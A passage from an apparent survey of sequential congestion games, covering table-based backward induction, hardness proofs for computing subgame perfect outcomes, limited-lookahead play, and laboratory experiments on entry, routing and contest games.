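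Ties do limited harm on extension-parallel networks. Groenland and Schäfer prove that when everybody has the same routes and costs, subgame perfect play always minimises the worst-off player's cost, even if ties lead to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the bike and metro example, the outcome with the long walk takes 5 and 6 minutes instead of 4 and 6, so the total rises but the slower traveller still takes 6 minutes. Without ties, the two ratios are equal on these networks, because the subgame perfect outcomes are the same as the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

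Outside these networks, removing ties doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The examples with ratios near 3/2 and 7/5 have no ties that matter. In Hassin and Yovel's example with three jobs and two unrelated machines, every choice is strictly best, and the ratio still approaches 3. For symmetric congestion games without ties, nobody knows whether the sequential price of anarchy has an upper limit that holds for every number of players.

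## Computing the outcome when the game is large

Backward induction visits every history after which somebody has to move. With $n$ players and $m$ options there are

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{n-1} = \frac{m^n-1}{m-1}$$

of them, which is 7 for three drivers and two roads but 1,743,392,200 for 20 players and three options. The larger game is still short to write down. Each player needs one payoff for each option and each number of users, so 1,200 numbers describe it completely. Computer scientists call a game hard to solve when no method gets from this short description to the outcome in a reasonable time.

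### One row for each set of counts

A subgame of a crowding game depends on earlier moves only through the counts of players who have chosen each resource, so one table row can represent all histories with the same counts. The counts also determine whose turn it is, because they add up to the number of players who have moved.

Let $c$ be the counts so far, $c+e_j$ the same counts with one more user on option $j$, and $F(c)$ the final counts that follow from $c$. The algorithm is:

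1. For every $c$ that adds up to $n$, set $F(c) = c$.
2. Take the totals $k = n-1, n-2, \ldots, 0$ in turn. For every $c$ that adds up to $k$, the mover is player $i = k+1$. Find the option $j$ with the highest $S_{ij}\big(F_j(c+e_j)\big)$, record it as the choice at $c$, and set $F(c) = F(c+e_j)$.
3. Start with nobody on any option and follow the recorded choices.

The number of rows is $\binom{n+m-1}{m}$. This is the number of ways to divide the $n-1$ players other than the next mover among $m+1$ groups, counting only the group sizes, with one group for each option and one for those who have yet to move.

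| Players | Options | Histories | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,743,392,200 | 1,540 |
| 100 | 3 | about $2.6 \times 10^{47}$ | 171,700 |
| 20 | 20 | about $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 68,923,264,410 |

With three options, the table grows roughly with the cube of the number of players, so a laptop can handle hundreds of players. When there are as many options as players, adding one player and one option makes the table nearly four times as large. This growth limits the table method, but some special cases, such as serial dictatorship, can be solved faster another way.

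The table assumes that an indifferent player's choice depends only on the counts, as it does under a fixed ranking of the options. It therefore misses some solutions when there are ties. In the example with two identical resources, player 3 always joins player 1, and so chooses differently after two histories with the same counts.

A larger table covers these cases too. Each row stores the set of all final counts that can follow, computed with the rule for listing outcomes from the section on ties. With 20 players and three options, no set has more than 231 members.

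Merging histories that lead to the same loads may not shrink the table when players have different weights. For example, if jobs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on choose between two machines, no two histories of the same length lead to the same loads, so every history needs its own row.

### When all players have the same payoffs

The table is unnecessary if all players have the same payoff function. *Chinese Restaurant Game* (Wang, Chen and Liu, 2011) studies customers who choose tables in turn and dislike sharing. It too defines a subgame by the next customer and the number of people at each table, and it shows how to find the final number of customers at each table directly.

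If customers choose greedily, one after another, the resulting counts $n^*$ satisfy the equilibrium condition. In the two-road game, the greedy drivers choose A, B and A in turn, for payoffs of 9, 7 and 6, so $n^*$ is two on A and one on B. Under subgame perfect play, each customer then takes the table with the highest payoff at its final count, among those that have not yet reached that count. The first driver therefore takes B, where the final payoff is 7, and the other two take A.

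The method also covers histories that should never occur. If a table already has more people than $n^*$ allows, we remove the table and the people sitting there, then repeat the calculation for the remaining tables and people. After BB, for example, road B has one driver too many, so we remove it and its two drivers, and driver 3 takes A.

*Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) uses counts to describe games in which several players move at once. In its example, 20 cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes in waves of five. Each driver sees how many cars are already in each lane and cares only about cars that chose the same lane earlier or at the same time. At most 240 payoffs describe the whole game.

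### Why routes are harder

Histories with the same number of users on every road can also be merged when players choose routes. This helps much less, because even a small network can have many roads and far more routes. For example, a row of 31 junctions, each joined to the next by two parallel roads, has only 60 roads but more than a billion routes.

The last driver still has an easy problem, which is to find the shortest path given what each road would cost with one more user. An earlier driver has to know how later drivers would respond to each possible route. A complete strategy for driver 2 must contain a reply to every route that driver 1 might take, and writing it out could take too long for any computer. Correa and colleagues therefore ask only for the outcome, which is one route per driver. They prove that finding even this is NP-hard with as few as two drivers in a symmetric network,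 where everybody has the same origin and destination.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a map of towns has a Hamiltonian path, a route along its roads that visits every town exactly once. A proposed route is easy to check, though finding one may be very difficult. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

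### A road network that contains a puzzle

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to show that solving it would also solve a known NP-hard problem. Correa and colleagues use the Hamiltonian path problem, turning any map of towns into a road network in which driver 1's cost shows whether the map has a Hamiltonian path.

Take four towns in a line, each connected to the next. The network has these roads, with costs per user:

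- A direct road from the start to the destination costs 21.
- An access road from the start to a junction costs 9. From the junction, free roads lead to all the towns.
- Driving through a town costs 2, and a free road leads from each town to the destination.
- A road between two connected towns costs 0.1, and there is one in each direction.

Driver 1 moves first. Driver 2's best reply depends on whether driver 1 has left a town empty.

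| Driver 1's route | Driver 2's best reply | Cost to driver 1 | Cost to driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town | access road and another town | 18 + 2 = 20 | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Three towns | access road and the fourth town | 18 + 6 + 0.2 = 24.2 | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| All four towns | direct road | 9 + 8 + 0.3 = 17.3 | 21 |
| Direct road | access road and any town | 21 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

If a town is empty, driver 2 can share the access road at a cost of 20, which is less than the 21 for the direct road. If driver 1 is in every town, driver 2 would also have to share a town, for a cost of 18 + 4 = 22, so the direct road is better. Driver 1 visits all four towns only to keep driver 2 off the access road, because this lowers driver 1's cost by 9 while the extra towns add only 6.3.

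Now suppose three towns are each connected only to a fourth town in the middle. This map has no Hamiltonian path. To reach every town, driver 1 has to pass through the middle town twice and use at least four connecting roads instead of three, so the cost is at least 17.4. If the rules forbid passing through a place twice, driver 1 cannot block every town and has a cost of at least 20. Either way, a cost of 17.3 means the map has a Hamiltonian path, and a higher cost means it has none.

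The same construction works for a map with $v$ towns. The access road has cost $a = 2v+1$, the direct road has cost $2a+3$, and each connecting road has some cost $\varepsilon$ below $1/v$. Driver 1's cost is exactly $a + 2v + \varepsilon(v-1)$ if there is a Hamiltonian path, and at least $\varepsilon$ more if there is none. With $n$ drivers, the direct road costs each user $(2a+3)/(n-1)$ times the number of users, so all the others can share it at a cost of at most $2a+3$ each. A fast method for finding the outcome would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian path problem quickly.

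Correa and colleagues also show that with two drivers, deciding whether driver 1 can keep the cost at or below a given figure is in NP. The evidence is a pair of routes, and a shortest-path calculation confirms that driver 2's route is a best reply. With more drivers, it is unclear what the evidence could be, because driver 2's choice depends on what driver 3 would do after each alternative.

### Many players and PSPACE

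With many players the problem becomes harder still. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that finding a subgame perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete in general congestion games and in scheduling on unrelated machines. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Backward induction can run in polynomial memory by working through one branch at a time, recording the result and reusing the memory for the next branch.

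The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a statement such as "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$ that makes this formula true" holds, where each variable is true or false. This is equivalent to a game in which one player sets some of the variables, trying to make the formula true, and the other sets the rest, trying to make it false.

In the scheduling version, each variable has a job that chooses between a "true" machine and a "false" machine. The lengths of the later jobs are chosen so that each has one best reply to the jobs before it, and together their choices compute the formula's value as a circuit of logic gates would. The last jobs then put a little extra load on the machines of the "for every" jobs if the formula is true, or on those of the "there is" jobs if it is false. The variable jobs foresee this, so the "for every" jobs try to make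 the formula false and the "there is" jobs try to make it true. The outcome therefore shows whether the statement holds.

Neither proof settles whether the outcome of a crowding game with many options is hard to compute, because the scheduling proof relies on jobs that add different loads and the other relies on players who choose sets of resources.

The outcome is also hard to compute when drivers choose a road at every junction. *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games* (Ismaili, 2018) studies a model in which each road lets out one driver per round and the rest wait in a queue. Computing a subgame perfect equilibrium in this model is PSPACE-hard even though every road has the same length and capacity, so the difficulty does not come from complicated numbers. Deciding whether one driver can guarantee arrival by a given time, whatever the others do, is PSPACE-complete.

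### The same network with simultaneous choice

A pure Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game is easy to find when all drivers have the same origin and destination. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) replace each road with $n$ copies that hold one driver each, where $n$ is the number of drivers. The cost of the $k$-th copy is the cost to each driver when $k$ drivers use the original road. A minimum-cost flow of $n$ drivers through the new network then gives an equilibrium, and there are well-known fast algorithms for finding such a flow.

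Since costs never fall as a road fills up, the cheapest flow can use the copies of each road in order. A road with three drivers then contributes the sum of its costs at one, two and three users, which is its term in Rosenthal's potential. The cheapest flow therefore minimises the potential, so no driver can gain by switching.

In the four-town network, the two copies of the access road cost 9 and 18, those of the direct road cost 21 and 42, and those of each town cost 2 and 4. The cheapest flow for two drivers sends both along the access road and then through different towns. This flow costs 9 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 31, compared with 32 if one driver takes the direct road. Each driver's own cost is 18 + 2 = 20. The flow does not use the connections between the towns, because a driver has no reason to visit a second town when the other driver's route is fixed.

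The contrast arises because solving the sequential game requires predicting how later drivers will react to each route, not merely because subgame perfection is a stricter concept. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Selten proposed in 1975, is also stricter than Nash equilibrium, since it has to withstand tiny probabilities that players make mistakes. Yet *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a version of the minimum-cost flow method finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time for the simultaneous symmetric network game.

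Finding an equilibrium under simultaneous play also becomes hard when drivers have different origins and destinations. Fabrikant and colleagues show that finding a pure equilibrium is then PLS-complete. PLS covers problems that one can solve by making small improvements until none is left, though this may take an enormous number of steps. The problem stays hard if players can randomise. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an equilibrium, mixed or pure, is complete for a related class, CLS, even if each road's cost is proportional to its use. Checking a proposed pure equilibrium takes only one shortest-path calculation per driver, but no comparable check is known for a subgame perfect outcome.

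### Outcomes that nobody can compute

Groenland and Schäfer argue that if no one can compute a subgame perfect outcome efficiently, it is doubtful as a prediction of what players will do. The argument does not assume that players use backward induction. If two drivers always reached that outcome quickly by some other means that a computer could imitate, such as habit or a rule of thumb, one could solve the Hamiltonian path problem by building the town network and watching driver 1.

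Hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they concern the worst case, and the network in the proof was built to encode a puzzle. With two drivers and costs proportional to use, driver 1's cost is never more than twice that of the shortest route on an empty network. One can therefore ignore any route that costs more than that even when empty, list the others from the cheapest up, and find driver 2's best reply to each. The search can stop when the next route would cost more on an empty network than the best result so far. This leaves few routes to try on a map where most detours are long. It saves almost nothing in the four-town network, because all the routes that leave a town empty come before the one that driver 1 wants.

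Paes Leme and colleagues note that artificial intelligence researchers have long computed subgame perfect play in board games, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Alpha-beta search, for example, skips moves that cannot affect the result. But it assumes two players with opposite interests, so it does not apply directly to a game with many drivers.

The outcome is also easier to compute in games with more structure. It is easy to find in crowding games with few options or identical payoffs, and in networks where the sequential outcome must match an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In cost-sharing games without ties, the earlier argument that fills the cheapest resource first also works as a fast algorithm, as Paes Leme and colleagues show, and players need not know who moves next. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) shows a similar divide for games in which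 one player commits first. Finding the equilibrium is intractable in general, but takes polynomial time if every player chooses one resource from the same list and costs change in only one direction as use grows.

The argument from computability applies to simultaneous games too. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) raises the question whether people in congestion games play equilibrium strategies, given how hard these can be to find. In sequential games the problem arises sooner, with only two drivers who want to make the same journey. The efficiency bounds still hold, because a limit on the sequential price of anarchy applies to every subgame perfect outcome, including those that nobody can compute. But the argument weakens the claim that players in a large network will reach one particular outcome, which is another reason Groenland and Schäfer give for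 studying players with limited foresight.

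## Predicting real players, who may look only a few moves ahead

Backward induction assumes that the first of a hundred drivers works out what the other ninety-nine will do. Most drivers probably think about the next few cars at most. Groenland and Schäfer define a solution for players with this kind of limited foresight, so one can check whether a forecast depends on how far the players look ahead.

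### Solving only the next few moves

Suppose every player looks $k$ movers ahead, including themselves. On each turn, the player applies backward induction to the next $k$ movers, as if the game ended after them, and makes the first choice in that solution. Near the end of the order, players look only as far as the last mover. The result is a $k$-lookahead outcome. Greedy choice is the case $k = 1$, and full foresight is the case $k = n$. The method comes from chess, where Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that a program search a few moves deep, score the positions it reaches and work backwards from the scores. In a congestion game, the score is each player's cost if nobody else joins.

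In an example from Groenland and Schäfer, three players choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Each user's cost is $2x$ on $r$ or $t$ and $1.5x$ on $s$, where $x$ is the number of players using that resource. Player 1 can use $r$ or $s$, player 2 can use $s$ or $t$, and player 3 can use only $t$.

When $k = 2$, player 1 considers player 2 but ignores player 3. If player 1 takes $s$, player 2's cost would be 3 for sharing $s$ and 2 for having $t$ alone. Player 1 therefore expects to be alone on $s$ at a cost of 1.5, which is lower than the cost of 2 on $r$, and takes $s$. Player 2 then takes player 3 into account. Sharing $t$ with player 3 would cost 4, so player 2 joins player 1 on $s$, and each has a cost of 3.

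| $k$ | Outcome | Costs to 1, 2, 3 | Total | Who would switch if the others stayed put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s, t, t$ | 1.5, 4, 4 | 9.5 | player 2 to $s$, to pay 3 |
| 2 | $s, s, t$ | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | player 1 to $r$, to pay 2 |
| 3 | $r, s, t$ | 2, 1.5, 2 | 5.5 | nobody |

This is a crowding game without ties if we treat a forbidden option as one with a very high cost. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees that the last outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but not that the outcomes for shorter horizons are.

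### Where the horizon changes only who gets which place

For some games a forecaster doesn't need to know $k$. On extension-parallel networks without ties, where everyone has the same routes and costs, full foresight leads to exactly the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, and Groenland and Schäfer prove that every shorter horizon does too. The price of anarchy is therefore the same for every $k$.

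Suppose greedy players fill the network one at a time, and list the places in the order they take them. A first mover who looks $k$ moves ahead, counting their own, expects the first $k$ places on the list to fill up, and picks one of them. The second mover picks from the first $k+1$ places, except the one already taken, and so on. All $n$ players end up in the first $n$ places on the list, however far ahead they look.

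How far ahead players look affects who gets which place. In the two-road game, the first driver takes A when choosing greedily or looking two movers ahead, and takes B only with full foresight. Full foresight always gives the first mover the lowest-cost place in the final pattern, but a longer horizon short of that may be worse for the first mover than a shorter one. Groenland and Schäfer show this with two roads, $r$ and $s$, where each of $x$ users has a cost of $x$ on $r$ and $x + 0.5$ on $s$. With five drivers, three always end up on $r$ at a cost of 3 and two on $s$ at a cost of 2.5.

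| $k$ | Users of $r$ and $s$ that the first driver expects | Expected cost on $r$, on $s$ | First driver takes | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in all | 1, 1.5 | $r$ | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | $r$ | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1.5 | $s$ | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2.5 | $r$ | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2.5 | $s$ | 2.5 |

The fourth row is worse than the third because the first driver leaves out the fifth, who will make $r$ the dearer road.

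On any series-parallel network that is not extension-parallel, there is a game without ties in which greedy play and full foresight have no outcome in common. These games are all modelled on the game with routes $rt$, $su$ and $ru$ in the section on recognising games.

### Greedy play when there are ties

When players can be indifferent between routes, greedy play, which has the shortest lookahead, reaches Nash equilibria more reliably than longer lookahead. On extension-parallel networks, the greedy outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, even with ties. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis had already proved that greedy play always reaches an equilibrium on the larger class of series-parallel networks. In the bike-and-metro example, a greedy first traveller never takes the long walk, because greedy players don't consider how an indifferent player will reply.

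Groenland and Schäfer add that greedy play on a series-parallel network always minimises Rosenthal's potential. With affine costs, the total cost is then at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. So it is not obvious that foresight would lower the total cost on these networks.

The comparison changes when players save money by sharing a resource. Suppose player 1 can use $r$, which costs 1 in total, or $s$, which costs 4/3 in total, and player 2 can use only $s$. A greedy player 1 takes $r$ and pays 1, while one who looks ahead shares $s$ and pays 2/3. Groenland and Schäfer prove that for games of this kind, with one resource per player and no ties, only full foresight guarantees an equilibrium.

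A little foresight can also do harm. Let five players choose between $r$, whose total cost of 5 they split, and $s$, which costs 6 for a lone user and 2 each for two or more. Greedy players all take $r$ and pay 1 each. Players who look two ahead compare 2.5 on $r$ with 2 on $s$, so they all take $s$ and pay 2 each. With a horizon of three or more they go back to $r$. (Groenland and Schäfer state that every horizon between 1 and $n$ misses the best outcome with costs of this form, but that holds only while fewer than half the players are in view.)

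### Choosing a horizon

Groenland and Schäfer argue for a short horizon on practical grounds. To solve the whole game, a player needs to know who is still to come, what they can choose and what they prefer, but often knows this only for the next few arrivals. Groenland and Schäfer also cite experimental evidence that people look further ahead than greedy players but not all the way to the end.

A short horizon also reduces the computation when each player's options are listed explicitly. With three options and $k = 3$, each mover compares 27 endings, however many players there are. On a road network this advantage can disappear, because the routing problem can be computationally hard even with two drivers, when $k = 2$ already gives full foresight.

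*On lookahead equilibria in congestion games* (Bilò, Fanelli and Moscardelli, 2015) studies a different concept from $k$-lookahead outcomes. Its "lookahead equilibria" extend the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game to players who predict one another's reactions with limited computing power. A 1-lookahead equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, not a greedy outcome. For larger $k$, a $k$-lookahead equilibrium may not exist, whereas a $k$-lookahead outcome always does.

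### An entry game in the laboratory

A direct test of the farsighted solution would need a congestion game with a fixed order of moves, choices that later players can see, payoffs that everyone knows, and a first mover who gains by looking ahead. Experiments that meet all four conditions are hard to find, and the ones below each meet some of them.

The two-player entry game in *Cooperation through Coordination in Two Stages* (Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner, 2018) is the closest in form. In every round, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 5 and either enters or stays out. A player who enters alone earns their number. If both enter, each earns a third of their own number, and staying out earns nothing. The players were students, who kept the same partner for 60 rounds. In one treatment (43 pairs), they chose simultaneously. In another (40 pairs), one player always moved first, and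 the other saw that player's choice but not their number. In the third (44 pairs), each player could act immediately or wait and see what the other had done.

Payoffs were therefore not public when players chose. The benchmarks were the equilibrium of the one-shot game and the highest joint profit. Subgame perfection was not named as a benchmark, but backward induction is easy here. Entering always earns something, so the second mover enters whatever the first mover did, and the first mover enters too. Repeating the game doesn't change this if both players know which round is the last. The order of moves should make no difference, and a pair should earn about 120 over the 60 rounds.

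Pairs earned far more than that. They averaged 163.2 when they chose simultaneously, 167.9 when they could wait and 170.2 when they chose in a fixed order. Only the difference between 163.2 and 170.2 is statistically significant. With a fixed order, the best cooperative plan would have earned 216.

| Player's number | First mover enters | Second mover enters after entry | Second mover enters after the first stays out |
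|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 28% | 93% |
| 2 | 44% | 42% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Backward induction predicts 100 per cent throughout the table. A short horizon can't explain the misses in the third column, because the second mover moves last in the round and even a greedy player would enter. A second mover who holds a 1 and stays out gives up a third of a point so that the partner can keep the full value, presumably hoping for a return favour. Such players made the fixed order work well. In the highest-earning pairs, no second mover with a 1 entered after the partner, whereas in the lowest-earning pairs three-quarters did. The spread of profits was nearly twice as wide as with simultaneous choice, and 35 per cent of the pairs earned less than the simultaneous average.

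First movers earned 86.9 on average and second movers 83.3, although theory predicts no advantage. The gap is small compared with the standard deviation of 13.8 in each role. It may also be partly due to luck, because the same two sequences of numbers were used for every pair.

When players could choose their own timing, they waited in about 36 per cent of first-stage decisions. The most common plan was to stay out with a 1, wait with a 2 or 3, and enter at once with a 4 or 5. Others waited to hide their intentions. The few who nearly always waited eventually entered 98 per cent of the time, and their partners entered 90 per cent of the time in response.

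### Choosing a road at every junction

In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) tested a network with public costs, made up of 12 road segments that formed eight three-segment routes. Students in groups of 18 travelled through it 50 times. In five groups, each student chose a whole route at the start. In five others, students chose one segment at a time and saw how many players had reached each junction.

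The prediction for the second condition comes from backward induction over the three stages. For every possible number of arrivals at each of the last junctions, Mak and colleagues calculated how the players there would split. They then used the resulting costs to solve the middle junctions, and finally the first choice. This benchmark is close to subgame perfection, but all players at a stage choose simultaneously, so nobody moves first. In equilibrium every player has a cost of 100, so there is no better route for an early mover to take.

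Both conditions have the same predicted traffic, and in both the averages came close to it.

| | Predicted | Whole route | Segment by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players taking the first left-hand segment | 6 | 6.31 | 6.27 |
| Players on the busiest route | 8 | 7.55 | 7.69 |
| Players on the two routes nobody should use | 0 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Total cost per round | 1,800 | 2,037.8 | 2,001.2 |

The subjects who saw the traffic responded to it, and they changed route between rounds less often than those who chose whole routes, 24.4 times on average against 28.5. But their total cost was still 11 per cent above the prediction, compared with 13 per cent for whole routes.

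This supports the equilibrium as a forecast of average traffic among people who make the same trip repeatedly. It is much weaker evidence that they use backward induction. The data fit a model in which subjects respond to the previous round's costs, regret not taking routes that would have been cheaper, and tend to stick with their last choice. Players can reach this equilibrium without solving the game, and because the prediction is the same in both conditions, comparing them can't show whether players relied on foresight or habit.

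### Other experiments with roads and queues of choices

Experience also brings average traffic near equilibrium when players cannot see each other's choices within the round. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 subjects choose repeatedly between a main road and a side road. The mean number of subjects on each road was close to the pure equilibrium, but the numbers fluctuated until the end. The equilibrium can therefore forecast average traffic well but traffic on a given morning poorly.

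Information can make traffic worse. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) compared a network with and without online information for drivers already on their way. Theory predicted that the information would raise total travel costs, and it did in nearly every one of the 12 groups of 12. The prediction came from an equilibrium in which drivers can revise their route when they learn more, not from subgame perfection among drivers who move in turn. In Noussair and Qiao's *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2026), giving everyone information about past congestion reduced efficiency at first but improved it in the long run.

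Seeing earlier choices seems to help most when players benefit from choosing the same option. In *A Network Ridesharing Experiment with Sequential Choice of Transportation Mode* (2018), Mak, Seale and colleagues found that letting travellers see even some earlier choices could lead to efficient coordination, though more slowly when they saw less. Theory predicted this, but sharing a ride lowers its cost, so the result doesn't carry over to games where crowding raises costs.

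Earlier choices may also carry information. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reports an internet experiment with more than 6,000 subjects that added direct payoff effects, including a first-mover advantage, to a game in which people learn from others' choices. In such a game, someone may join a crowd because they believe the others know something, so their choice is weak evidence of how far ahead they look.

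### A comparison from contests

*Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2024) used subgame perfection as its explicit benchmark in a different kind of game, where payoffs were public and early movers had an advantage. Groups of three competed for a prize of 240 points. Each player's chance of winning was their share of the total investment, and everyone lost what they had invested. In one treatment, 81 subjects played 25 rounds in fixed roles, moving one after another and seeing the earlier investments.

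| Mover | Predicted investment | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.2 | 64.4 |
| Second | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Third | 40.0 | 79.7 |

In theory, the first mover invests heavily and the others hold back. In the experiment, third movers invested the most, and first movers learned not to provoke them. Against the average investments of the first two players, a third mover would have done best by investing about 48 points. Investing 80 instead reduced the expected profit by only about 5 points. In the two-road game, driver 3 would lose more by carrying out the threat to follow driver 1 onto road B, and neither this contest nor the entry game shows whether people would accept such a loss.

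### A test that would separate the horizons

The three-player example with $r$, $s$ and $t$ would make a simple, direct test, since each horizon leads to a different outcome. Player 2's choice after player 1 takes $s$ is easy to interpret, because a greedy player takes $t$ and a player who anticipates player 3's move takes $s$.

Player 1's choice is harder to interpret. Taking $r$ always costs 2. Taking $s$ costs 1.5 if player 2 is greedy and 3 if player 2 looks ahead, so $s$ is the better choice if player 1 thinks player 2 is less than one-third likely to look ahead. A subject who takes $s$ may therefore be shortsighted, or may see the whole game and expect player 2 to be shortsighted. To tell which, the experimenter would have to ask subjects what they expect, or have them play against a program whose horizon the subjects know. Groenland and Schäfer's definition gives every player the same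 horizon, and they leave games with mixed horizons to future work.
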